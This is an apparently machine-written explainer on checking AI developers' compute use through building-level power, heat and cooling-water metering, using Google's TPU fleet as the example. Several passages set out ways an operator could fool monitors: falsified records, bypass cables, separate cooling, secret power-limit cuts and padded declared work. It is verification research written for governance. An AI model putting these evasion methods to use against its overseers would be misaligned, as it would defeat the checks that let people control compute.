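# Data-center-level monitoring as an alternative to on-chip metering when one firm runs the whole fleet

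## The verification problem when one firm runs every chip

Data-center-level monitoring is a proposed way to check what an AI developer does with its computing hardware by inspecting the building instead of the chips. An inspector can measure the electricity the building draws, the heat it gives off and the traffic on its cables, and can read the operator's records of which team used which machines. Researchers who design checks on AI development have often hoped to use meters built into the chips. Such meters are hard to trust when the company under inspection designed the chips, owns the buildings and wrote the software that runs in them, which is roughly Google's position with its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Whether meters and records at the building can replace them depends on what the inspector wants to verify and who produced the evidence.

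### What the rules count

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, such as a TPU or one of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Each multiplication or addition it performs is an operation, and an operation on floating-point numbers, the usual format in AI, is called a FLOP. Developers use accelerators mainly for training and inference. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to adjust a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior. In inference, the finished model answers requests and its weights stay fixed. A chip doesn't reach its advertised peak speed in either job because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Its utilization is the share of that peak it achieves.

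Rules on large AI models often set thresholds by the number of operations used in training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Large training runs need physical infrastructure that uses a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can restrict access to advanced chips. The number of operations is also a measurable, though rough, proxy for what a model can do. Data and algorithms are much harder to detect, restrict or measure.

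The best-known threshold comes from US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Owners also had to report any cluster of machines in a single data center with fast enough networking and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), but 10^26 remains a convenient reference point. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

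An invented fleet gives a feel for these numbers. Suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, drawing 100 megawatts in all. The peak of this example fleet is 10^20 operations per second, exactly the order's line for clusters. At an assumed utilization of 40 percent it performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

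or about 29 days. It crosses the European line on the third day. In chip-hours (one accelerator in use for one hour, the usual unit of billing) the full run costs about 69 million. If utilization were only 20 percent, the same run would take 58 days and twice as many chip-hours. An outsider who knows how many chips ran, and for how long, therefore still does not know how many operations they performed.

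The order relied on developers to calculate this total themselves, as the European Act does. Ansari found that none of the American, European and British approaches includes an independent technical means of checking a reported training figure. Chip-level metering is meant to fill that gap. A counter inside each accelerator would record the operations it performed, and some designs would also log the data passing in and out. A verifier (a regulator, a treaty body or an appointed auditor) could then add up the counts and compare the total with the developer's report. Ansari judges that the idea still needs research and development.

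### One firm in every role

Most discussion of these checks assumes that several companies are involved. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as owning very little of the hardware they use; they rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. If one of them says it trained a model on 20,000 GPUs for two months, the claim can be checked against the chipmaker's sales ledger, the cloud company's inventory and billing records, and the developer's invoice. To hide half the run, the developer would need the cloud company to falsify its accounts, or at least to ignore the discrepancy.

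In a self-operated fleet, the firm that develops the AI also runs the accelerators, and often designed them too. Google designs the TPUs, its software assigns jobs to them, its laboratory Google DeepMind trains the Gemini models on them, and Google's own products are among the main uses of those models. The company may charge one department for using another's chips, but it keeps the records for both sides of the transaction. A few outsiders also hold relevant records. The chip manufacturer has a record of how many chips it shipped, and the electricity company has a record of how much energy it delivered, but neither has a record of what the chips computed.

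Google is also the largest case, as Epoch AI estimates that it held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at around 25 percent of the capacity sold since 2022, with TPUs supplying about three quarters of Google's share.

Outsiders already have difficulty estimating who uses this hardware. Epoch AI estimated how much capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025, expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. For OpenAI, which has published its total power capacity, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.25 to 2.19 million. For Google DeepMind, it runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million, a width Epoch AI attributes to its uncertainty over how Google internally divides its fleet among DeepMind, cloud customers and other AI applications. These estimates rely on mostly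 public information. A regulator with legal powers could ask Google for the number, but it would then be relying on Google's own figure.

A firm may run only part of its fleet, and Google is becoming a less clear example of one that runs all of it. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) counts nearly 100 TPU customers, some of whom now have the chips in their own data centers. Those deliveries began in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that TPUs now serve AI models in production at Meta, and Oracle plans to offer them in its cloud in 2027, according to *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute* (Hale, 2026). More of the buildings also belong to other companies. *Google now guarantees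 $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it does not own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September. Google also rents some capacity from SpaceX.

Each of these deals means that another company keeps records that could be compared with Google's. But those records probably help least with the computation a verifier would most want to see. Ghoshal notes that Google still keeps most of its TPUs, either for internal use or to rent out through its own cloud, and quotes its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the company's first priority is to allocate what it needs to compete at the frontier.

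Other firms combine the roles in other ways. Amazon designs the Trainium and Inferentia accelerators. According to its *Maia 200* announcement, Microsoft runs its own accelerator in its data center near Des Moines, and its Superintelligence team will use the chip to improve in-house models. Meta also has custom chips, although according to Epoch AI, Meta and Microsoft make far fewer than Google and Amazon. OpenAI has developed an inference chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom, for deployment with Microsoft and other partners. OpenAI is then both the chip designer and the AI developer, but a partner that runs the data center can keep its own records.

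### Who made the evidence

Suppose a verifier learns that the example fleet drew 96 megawatts at noon on Tuesday. If the figure comes from the operator's building-management software, it is operator-produced evidence, and an employee with the right password could have changed it. If it comes from a meter that the verifier bought, calibrated, sealed and fixed to the incoming supply, it is verifier-produced evidence, and changing it takes physical work, such as running a cable around the meter or breaking the seal. The verifier's reading is therefore more trustworthy, even if the two figures match.

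The operator produces the usage logs, internal bills, job schedules and training records. Less obviously, it also produces the output of a meter in a chip it designed. The chip can sign its report cryptographically, which makes the report an attestation, but a signature shows only that the message came from a device holding a certain key. In a self-operated fleet, the firm under inspection chose the circuit, had the key installed and approves the software that runs on the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for on-chip verification. It also notes that in typical designs the hardware vendor decides which system software a chip will accept. When a developer buys chips from Nvidia, the vendor making that decision is at least a separate company from the developer.

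Agreement among operator-produced records also proves little. If the usage log, the internal bill and the power log all show 60,000 busy chips, the three records may not be independent evidence, since a firm that falsified the first would take care to make the others match. The firm might make a mistake, and auditors do catch falsified records through such mismatches. A sealed meter that agrees with the log is much stronger evidence, because the operator could not have changed its reading through software.

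An operator can also manipulate the evidence a verifier produces. It can switch on idle equipment to raise a power reading, or run a pointless program so that the chips look busy with something permitted. The meter would be accurate, but the verifier would still draw the wrong conclusion. Instruments outside the chip are also coarse. For example, a power reading can't show which model is being trained. The operator's records can show the model, the team, the job and the hour, but the operator can edit all of them. Much of the case for and against facility-level evidence depends on how well a verifier can use a few trustworthy but crude measurements to check a large body of detailed records that nobody outside the firm has reason to trust.

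Compute accounting is the main proposal for combining the operator's records with independent evidence. In the version described by Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the data center keeps a register of what its chips have done, and the verifier checks it, for instance by rerunning a sample of the listed work on hardware that both sides trust. The data center then shows that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to allow a violation. The operator supplies the register, but the verifier can compare it with a fleet size obtained from other sources. Scher and Thiergart also argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centers, can often substitute for chip technology that does not yet exist. They had rival states in mind, and a company facing its own government's regulator is probably a milder opponent,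 though it has just as much control over its own chips.

### What there is to verify

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They divide the problem by whether the operator has declared a piece of work, that is, reported it to the verifier, and arrive at four subgoals:

- 1.A: declared work is what the operator says it is.
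- 1.B: the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
- 2.A: known data centers do no large-scale undeclared work.
- 2.B: there are no hidden data centers or other undeclared clusters large enough to matter.

If all four subgoals are met, no large-scale use of accelerators can have broken the rules, because every such use is declared and compliant. A system of checks is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, since a rational cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected. "Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Baker and colleagues doubt that power meters and similar sensors could detect much smaller uses, because small jobs could fall within the margin of error.

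They are fairly hopeful about evidence from outside the chip. They count network taps (devices that intercept the data passing between chips) and physical sensors such as power meters as two separate layers of verification, each of which could eventually cover all four subgoals without help from the chip's own security features. But they expect cheats to find ways around all the technical layers until research has advanced substantially. Besides power meters, their sensor layer needs tamper-proof enclosures around the servers and trusted computers to rerun samples of the declared work.

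In practice a regulator or treaty would ask for something more specific than a subgoal. Seven concrete goals cover most of what people want from chip-level metering:

1. How much hardware is running. The verifier wants a count of active accelerators at a known site, or at least an upper limit. Compute accounting cannot start without it, which makes this goal part of 2.A. It also helps to expose an undeclared cluster inside a known building, which Baker and colleagues place under 2.B.

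2. A pause at named sites. The operator has agreed to stop AI work in certain buildings, and the verifier checks that it has. This is 2.A with the permitted amount of work set to zero, so the verifier does not have to identify the work, only to notice it. A rule that halts work on one particular model while the rest of the building carries on is much harder to check.

3. No large undeclared training run. This is the central case of 2.A. In a 30-day month the example fleet has 72 million chip-hours to spend. If the verifier can account for 60 million of them, the other 12 million are far too few for a run of 10^26 operations, which needs 69 million. But unexplained hours add up, and after six such months there are enough for the whole run. Knowing that the chips were busy does not settle the matter either, since inference also keeps them busy. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its capacity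 in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training.

4. The size of a declared run. The operator admits to a run and reports 8 × 10^25 operations, just under the old American line. The verifier, under 1.A, wants to know whether that is true. If the operator based its figure on 40 percent utilization and the chips in fact achieved 50, the same chip-hours come to 10^26.

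5. Which model the operator trained or tested. A safety test is worth little if the operator ran it on a different model from the one it deploys. Scher and Thiergart make the authenticity of such tests one of their three main policy goals. It draws on both 1.A and 1.B, because the verifier has to establish which model this is before asking whether it has the right properties.

6. No hidden sites. This is the rest of 2.B. A meter is of no use at a building the verifier has never heard of. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onward than hunt for secret data centers, partly because advances in distributed training will let many scattered data centers act as one.

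7. The ability to stop a run. Strictly speaking this is enforcement, and Baker and colleagues keep it apart from verification, much as the nuclear inspectors report apparent violations and leave the response to governments. It belongs on the list because some chip-level designs would do both jobs: the chip counts its operations, and halts when its license runs out.

An operator can prove the size of a declared run by supplying evidence until the verifier is satisfied, but a run that never happened leaves no evidence to supply. To rule out an undeclared run, the verifier has to account for the whole fleet and check whether it had enough spare capacity for one. Building-level monitoring is most likely to outperform on-chip metering at this task because it measures every machine on the building's power supply at once, including any the operator left off its list.

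## Electricity and heat: counting how much hardware is running

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. A verifier can therefore measure a whole fleet's power use, in megawatts, at two points, the cables coming in and the cooling water going out, without relying on any on-chip metering. Estimating the number of machines from these measurements takes some knowledge of the hardware, and the number of operations takes much more.

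The example fleet draws 100 MW: 90 MW for the accelerators and the servers around them, and 10 MW for cooling and electrical losses. Each accelerator's share of the 90 MW is 900 watts. In 30 days the site uses

100 MW × 720 hours = 72,000 MWh, or 72 GWh.

If every chip ran at its peak speed throughout, the fleet would perform

10^20 operations per second × 2.59 × 10^6 seconds = 2.6 × 10^26 operations.

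No real workload comes close to that. At 40 percent utilization the total is a little over 10^26.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The example fleet's PUE is 100 ÷ 90, or 1.11. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* reports a PUE of 1.09 across the company's large data centers over the latest twelve months, compared with an industry average of 1.56. The invented figure is therefore about right for a firm of this kind.

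### From the substation to the chip

Grid power reaches a large site at medium voltage, and transformers step it down. A meter on the incoming supply covers everything on the site that runs on grid power, including the lights and the offices, and is likely to be the most accurate meter there. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Data Center Metering and Resource Guide* (2017) puts utility meters within 1 percent of the true value and lists solid-state power meters at 0.2 to 0.5 percent. Readings can also be frequent. Amazon Web Services' *Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE) Methodology* (2024) describes separate meters for the whole facility and for the computing equipment, which the company uses to recalculate PUE every minute.

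A 1 percent error in measuring 100 MW is 1 MW, enough to power about 1,100 chips at 900 watts each. This is a small error in counting machines, because at 40 percent utilization these chips would need about seven years to complete a run of 10^26 operations.

Subtracting the overhead is a bigger problem than metering the incoming power. The verifier has to subtract cooling and losses from the incoming 100 MW to get the 90 MW that the computers use, and cooling depends on the weather. At Google's campus in Storey County, Nevada, the PUE was 1.09 in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.22 in the third. For a computing load of 90 MW, overhead would rise from about 8 MW to about 20 MW, and the difference would be enough to run 13,000 chips. Storey County is an extreme case (the campus in Lancaster, Ohio, stayed at 1.04 all year), but a verifier who assumed a constant overhead in Storey County could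 miss a substantial cluster. The verifier would need meters on the cooling equipment too.

An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps the computers running when the grid fails, and many sites measure their computing load at its output. The simplest method is to read the UPS's display, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects to be accurate to within a few percent. The reading leaves out most of the cooling, though some sites also run cooling units from the UPS, and it includes power lost in the wiring between the UPS and the racks.

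Generators need their own meters because their power doesn't pass through the grid connection. The laboratory's handbook treats their output as negligible, because it is less than half a percent of a site's energy if they run only for routine tests. That is reasonable for an energy audit, but a verifier can't assume the operator will run them only for tests. The current international standard, ISO/IEC's *Power usage effectiveness (PUE)* (2026), counts on-site generation in kilowatt-hours and adds requirements for sites that cannot measure their total or computing energy in the specified way.

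The best description of how power reaches the racks is Meta's *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), which covers a 150 MW data center with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. Its five buildings contain 60 main switchboards, each rated at around 3 MW. These feed smaller switchboards, which supply the racks through panels limited to 197.5 kW each. Metering the main switchboards would therefore measure power in blocks of about 1,400 GPUs, and metering every panel would narrow that to about four racks, or 144 GPUs.

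The verifier has less to subtract at this level, but still some. Meta's plan set aside about 8 percent of the site's power for the network that links the GPUs. It allowed another 10 percent of server power for supporting services such as storage and ordinary servers, and 3 percent for the cooling racks that stand beside the GPUs. Different kinds of rack share the same switchboards, so the verifier needs a reliable map of which racks each one feeds.

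The power supply units in each rack convert alternating current to direct current and, conveniently, already report how much power they draw. At Meta, the metering circuit in each unit passes on a reading ten times a second, the unit averages the readings over one second, and the monitoring system logs the result every few seconds. But Ardestani and colleagues found that the units consistently overstate the rack's power, both when checked against an oscilloscope at the input of one rack and when the total for several racks was compared with the sensor on the panel that fed them. The likely causes are differences in averaging and a deliberate margin of caution, since an understated reading could lead an operator to overload a circuit. The rack totals closely matched the panel sensors when the team used the 70th percentile of each minute's readings instead of the maximum.

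An overstated reading can spoil a comparison between meters, even for a verifier who only wants an upper limit on the hardware. Suppose the panel meter reads 190 kilowatts and the readings from the power supplies on its racks also add up to 190, so all the power seems to have reached the listed racks. If the supplies overstate by 5 percent (an invented figure), the racks really draw about 181 kilowatts, and the other 9 go somewhere else. Adding up thousands of racks doesn't help, because a bias that every rack shares doesn't average out as random errors would.

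The final metering point is the chip itself. GPUs typically use more than 70 percent of the power in a Meta GPU rack, and processors, switches, network cards, fans and conversion losses use the rest. Across the whole site, 150 MW comes to about 1,800 watts per GPU, although the original plan limited each GPU to 960 watts. A meter on every chip would remove most of the need to subtract power used by other equipment. But Baker and colleagues point out that this may require altering servers to fit thousands of devices, one between each chip and its power supply, while a few standard meters may be enough for a whole building. Metering at the main switchboards seems a sensible compromise for counting hardware.

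### How many chips a megawatt can run

A server's power draw depends on what its chips are doing, so even a perfect reading of the servers' power doesn't settle the number of chips. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs at Brookhaven National Laboratory drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle, a median of 4.68 while training an image classifier in small batches, and 7.92 while training a language model. A stress test designed to push the server as hard as possible reached about 8.5 kilowatts, below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2.

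If a hall full of such servers draws 7.92 MW, dividing that by the manufacturer's rating gives about 6,200 GPUs. The true number is 8,000 if the servers are training language models, and about 34,000 if they are all idle.

Power use gives a much tighter upper limit on the number of busy chips than on the number installed. For most purposes the busy count matters more, since an idle chip trains nothing. A verifier who needs the number of installed chips has to count them on site, and can then use the power meter to check how many could have been busy.

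Idle power is a bigger problem when the operator has agreed to a pause. The H100 server used almost a quarter as much power when idle as it did when training a language model. If the example fleet behaved the same way, its computing equipment would still draw about 21 MW during a pause, and the verifier would have to detect any secret work as extra power above that level. An agreement to switch the machines off would be much easier to check, because even a small running cluster would then stand out.

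### What Google already measures

Google has published a fair amount about its own meters, mostly in work on efficiency and carbon emissions. Google (2012) based its PUE figures on hundreds of meters throughout its data centers and included losses in transformers, cables and backup supplies.

*Power Modeling for Effective Datacenter Planning and Compute Management* (Radovanovic, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google's data centers distribute and measure power. Transformers feed power distribution units (PDUs), each of which typically supplies a few thousand machines, along with network and cooling equipment. Every PDU has a meter, and Google collects the readings every five minutes. The sum of these readings, plus a few percent for unmetered loads such as office air conditioning, gives the power of the entire campus. The network equipment on a PDU has no separate meter, so the researchers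 use its maximum power as an estimate. Each machine also has a built-in power sensor, whose readings pass through the machine's operating system into a different database.

Google thus has two measurements of much the same power, one from the PDU meter and one from the machines. An inspector could compare them, as Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory advises operators to check the sum of their sub-meters against the main meter. But Google owns both sets of instruments, so an outsider would still need some meters of its own.

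The work by Radovanovic and colleagues also suggests a way to test an inventory. They built a statistical model that predicts a PDU's power from a list of its machines and how busy their ordinary processors are. On 47 PDUs held out of the training data, the model's average error was 2.2 percent. If an operator left a tenth of its machines off the list, the meter should read well above the prediction.

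This would probably work less well in a hall full of accelerators. An ordinary processor's activity can be a poor guide to how much power the accelerators beside it are using. The model worked for machines with accelerators partly because their power use varied little, whereas the power use of the H100 server at Brookhaven varied by a factor of more than four.

Before fitting the model, the researchers discarded readings more than 20 percent below the PDU's median for the day, which coincided with maintenance. They also discarded readings where power changed by more than the change in workload could explain, which they attributed mostly to faulty meter readings. This was sensible for their purposes, but a verifier would want to keep the discarded readings and ask about them, because power diverted to an unlisted cluster could produce the same kind of mismatch.

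In later work at Google, Schneider and Mattia (2024, *Carbon accounting in the Cloud*) track power use by individual machine. They take hourly averages of five-minute samples and separate each machine's idle power from the extra power it uses when working, using estimates where reliable measurements are missing. They note that doubling a server's utilization from 40 to 80 percent raises its power by only about 30 percent, so power is only a rough indicator of workload in ordinary servers too.

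Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, used a similar approach for the machines that serve Gemini. They measured power at the supplies of the trays that hold the accelerators and their host processors, then multiplied it by the hours each machine spent on the job and by the PUE to add cooling and losses. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours. A narrower calculation modeled on earlier studies, which mostly counted the active accelerators, gave 0.10. Any agreement that relies on energy figures would therefore have to specify which equipment they cover.

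Operators can also report wrong figures by mistake. Google had no obvious reason to falsify its PUE figures for the third quarter of 2012, but after publishing them it found miscalculations and raised the highest figure for any site from 1.18 to 1.25.

### Cooling water as a second meter

The electricity that the computers use turns into heat, and something has to carry that heat out of the building. Where water does the job, the heat it removes each second is

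heat = water flow × heat capacity × temperature rise.

Water has a heat capacity of about 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree Celsius. If the example fleet's 90 MW warms its cooling water by 10 degrees, the flow must be

90,000,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10) ≈ 2,150 kilograms per second,

or a little over two cubic meters. A verifier who measures that flow, and the temperature on either side of the computers, has measured the 90 MW without touching a power cable.

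A thermal meter consists of ordinary equipment, a flow meter and a matched pair of temperature sensors. Ultrasonic flow meters clamp onto the outside of a pipe, so the cooling can continue during installation, whereas installing an electrical meter safely usually means switching off part of the supply. But clamp-on flow meters need a long enough straight section of pipe to read accurately, and they are less accurate than good electrical meters. Any error in the flow causes the same percentage error in the calculated heat. An error of 0.1 degrees in a 10-degree temperature rise adds another 1 percent.

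The table below converts Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's accuracy figures into numbers of chips for the example fleet. The UPS row uses 3% for "a few percent", and the water row excludes temperature errors.

| What the meter measures | Typical error | Error in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming supply (100 MW), utility meter | up to 1% | up to 1,100 |
| Incoming supply (100 MW), solid-state meter | 0.2–0.5% | 220–560 |
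| UPS output (90 MW), built-in display | about 3% | 3,000 |
| Cooling water (90 MW), ultrasonic flow meter | 1–5% | 1,000–5,000 |

Measuring the heat in cooling water is a worse way to count chips than metering electricity, but it picks up the heat no matter where the electricity came from. Suppose the operator adds 10,000 undeclared accelerators to the same halls and runs them from a generator, or from a cable that bypasses the verifier's meter. The electricity meter still shows 90 MW of computing, while the cooling water carries 99 MW. Even a poor flow meter should reveal a gap of that size. Baker and colleagues suggest using heat as a sanity check, alongside inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

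The operator could respond by cooling the undeclared machines separately, for example with fans that blow the heat outdoors. The verifier would then have to look for extra pipes and vents as well as extra cables. The method may also be impractical at some sites, such as Meta's 150 MW data center, which has no central liquid cooling. The cooling racks next to its GPUs pass the heat to the air. Heat is harder to measure in a large volume of moving air than in liquid, because the air's speed and temperature vary from place to place.

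Heat measurements also respond slowly to changes in power. If the cooling loop holds 1,000 metric tons of water, a full circuit at 2,150 kilograms per second takes nearly eight minutes. If the chips' power jumped by 30 MW for half a second, the extra 15 megajoules would warm that water by less than four thousandths of a degree. Heat measurements would therefore miss the second-by-second patterns that might distinguish training from inference, but they would still show daily totals, which are enough to expose a hidden cluster that runs for weeks.

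Nuclear inspection offers a precedent for this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes a power monitor for research reactors that uses coolant flow and heat extraction to calculate how much plutonium the reactor has produced. It cites the device as an example of remote monitoring, which reduces the need for inspectors on site. Fishman (2024) sets out the same underlying calculation for McMaster University's 5 MW research reactor, using the coolant's mass flow and its inlet and outlet temperatures. *The Thermal Power Calibration of the SLOWPOKE-2 SMR* (Al Anid, 2025), a thesis on another small Canadian reactor, lists compliance with IAEA safeguards among the reasons for determining a reactor's thermal power accurately.

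The precedent is encouraging because the inspectors use heat to estimate something the operator might want to hide. But heat is a better guide to the number of fissions in a reactor than to the number of operations in a data center. Each fission releases nearly the same amount of energy, while the energy used per operation varies much more. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, changing only how many images the server processed at a time. The job took 123 kilowatt-hours with small batches and 30 with large ones.

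### Turning energy into an account of operations

Compute accounting, the comparison of declared work with what the fleet could have done, must handle this variation. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do it with sensors outside the chip. All three assume that the verifier has already confirmed the declared work and can trust the sensors.

The formulas use two kinds of utilization. During training, chips often repeat operations, because recalculating an intermediate result can be more efficient than storing it and fetching it from memory. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts each necessary operation only once, while hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) also counts the repeats. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

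The simplest method is to count chip-hours and assume that the operator ran its declared work efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × MFU).

The verifier chooses which MFU to assume, and should choose a high one so that it credits the operator with as few chip-hours as possible. Suppose the example fleet was busy for a whole 30-day month, or 72 million chip-hours, and the operator declares one run of 8 × 10^25 operations. At its peak, a chip performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. If the real MFU was 40 percent, the run took 56 million chip-hours, and the other 16 million went to undeclared work. If the verifier assumed 30 percent, it would calculate that the run needed 74 million chip-hours, more than the fleet had, and would miss the undeclared work. If it assumed 50 percent, it would credit the run with 44 million. It would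 then notice the missing 16 million, but would also query 11 million that the operator really had used for the declared run.

Utilization is hard to estimate. According to Baker and colleagues, it can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and software. They suggest starting from the best results on similar clusters or modeling the workload theoretically. The verifier could also help an inefficient operator reach the assumed level. For training, the possible error is limited because developers commonly achieve about 50 percent already and cannot exceed 100 percent.

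Another method is to estimate the number of operations from the power readings. The verifier multiplies the chips' power at each moment by the number of operations they perform per joule, and adds this up over the period:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × (operations per joule at time t) dt.

It compares that total with

hardware operations accounted for = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU).

The cautious choice here is to set HFU ÷ MFU to 1, which assumes that the chips did no recomputation. In Scher and Thiergart's example, this would leave 5 × 10^24 operations unexplained even if the operator had hidden nothing. A rule could limit or forbid recomputation, but a ban would make training substantially less efficient. The method suits inference better because inference normally involves no recomputation.

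Operations per joule are hard to estimate because they vary with number format, memory traffic, clock speed, temperature and chip wear. The operator controls several of these. Ardestani and colleagues projected that cutting the GB200's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce its performance by only 5 percent. If so, an operator that secretly lowered the limit could do about 14 percent more work with the same energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on the work an operator could conceal from power monitoring.

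Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic that a verifier could closely model the efficiency of any one workload. The verifier could then convert a given reading into one number of operations if the chips were training and another if they were running inference, and the operator would have to show the results of one or the other. They point out that mixed hardware creates a loophole. Suppose one server can perform either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, while its neighbor can perform either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could claim that the first server ran A and the second ran B, which accounts for 200 operations, when they actually ran the reverse and performed 400. The verifier can close the loophole by requiring the claimed arrangement to be efficient, with each workload on the server that suits it.

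A verifier could also match physical signatures. It counts chip-hours again, but gives credit only where the power pattern, the data traffic or some other outside measurement looks as it should for a declared workload:

chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours with the expected signature.

The verifier can learn what signature to expect by running the workload on similar hardware that it trusts, or by modeling it, so it doesn't have to guess the utilization. However, it must assume that the operator can't run the same workload in fewer chip-hours while keeping the signature intact, and nobody has established whether that is true.

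Matching signatures can support a chip-hour count that assumes efficient execution, because the power pattern might change if the operator found a faster way to run its declared work than the verifier had assumed. For training, that assumption is harder to combine with the estimate from power readings. Efficient training usually involves some recomputation, and the cautious version of the power estimate assumes none.

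For a self-operated fleet, counting chip-hours and assuming efficient execution is probably the most practical place to start, because existing types of meter can supply most of the evidence. But the calculation also depends on the chip's peak speed. If the operator understated that speed by 20 percent, every declared run would appear to have used 25 percent more chip-hours than it really did, and the difference would be available for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues worry that a chip vendor might collude with the operator to misstate this number, and suggest comparing the chip with known reference chips or taking it apart layer by layer to scan the circuit. An operator that designed the chip itself could misstate the number without a vendor's help. Google's recent TPU sales may help, since a verifier could test a chip at a customer's site, as long as Google uses the same model in its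 own buildings.

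## How much hidden computation a power reading leaves possible

A dishonest operator can do its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy it saves for work it doesn't report. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, published in November 2026 by Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, calculates how much computation an operator could hide from a power meter this way. For the chip they measured, the worst case is 1.16 times what the chip could have done at full speed on declared work. The most they hid in a real test was 0.41 times that amount.

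### Why an operation has no fixed energy cost

The paper describes a chip's power draw as

power = r × F + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one costs, and P₀ is the overhead, meaning the power the chip draws even when it computes nothing. A meter shows only the total. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules each (a picojoule, or pJ, is a trillionth of a joule) draws 200 watts above its overhead. So does a chip that performs 200 trillion at 1 picojoule each.

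The operator can change r through the number format, data values, memory use and supply voltage. Kimpson and colleagues measured the effect of the first three on an Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020, by running the same matrix multiplication in 60 ways.

Number format affected energy use the most. Switching from 8-bit integers (int8), the format that used the least energy, to 32-bit floating point, which used the most, multiplied energy use by about 13.5.

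Data values changed the energy used per operation by a factor of up to 1.88. A chip uses energy mainly when its transistors switch, so multiplying by the same number repeatedly takes less energy than multiplying by numbers whose bits keep changing. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) likewise found that energy depended less on the values in a matrix than on how much they changed from one row or column to the next. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that, in that earlier work, an A100 drew 67 percent more power on random values than on fixed ones and ran 4 percent slower, so each operation used about 1.7 times as much energy.

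Fetching data from more distant memory added only 4 percent, because a large matrix multiplication reuses each number many times. The authors expect a bigger effect in programs that spend more time waiting for memory. Even for large multiplications, *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) found that moving data took 17.9 percent of the energy when Nvidia's newer B200 ran a standard multiplication program. The paper's own program cut that share to 12.6 percent and the total energy by 5.5 percent. An operator with a private program of this kind could declare the standard one and use the saved energy for hidden computation.

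The energy an operation uses is proportional to the square of the chip's voltage. Chips lower their voltage when they run at a lower clock speed, so operations tend to use less energy at lower speeds. The cluster's administrators didn't let Kimpson and colleagues set the clock speed, so the researchers assumed that voltage can vary by about 10 percent either way, which means the energy per operation can vary by a factor of (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5.

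Across all 60 combinations, the energy used ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ, a factor of 25. The spread is much smaller, but still present, when the type of work is known. Liu and colleagues tested a model that assumed a fixed energy per FLOP on the B200, and it was wrong by 6 percent on average and 25 percent at worst. Their own model reduced the average error to 0.7 percent, but it needs data on activity inside the chip, such as the number of bytes that traveled along each path, which comes from the chip's own counters.

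### The energy budget and the capacity limit

The derivation assumes that the verifier's power meter is perfect and that the declared work ran, and in the number format the operator stated. A power meter can't confirm the second assumption, so the verifier needs another check, such as re-execution (running a sample of the work again).

Baker and colleagues list several ways an operator could overstate how much computation its declared work required. It could say it ran a job more often than it did, submit a program containing useless steps that it skipped, or declare inference whose answers it could predict with less computation. Each would free energy and time for hidden work. They suggest looking for duplicate jobs, inspecting the code, and requiring the intermediate results of a computation as well as its output. They consider the useless steps the hardest to catch.

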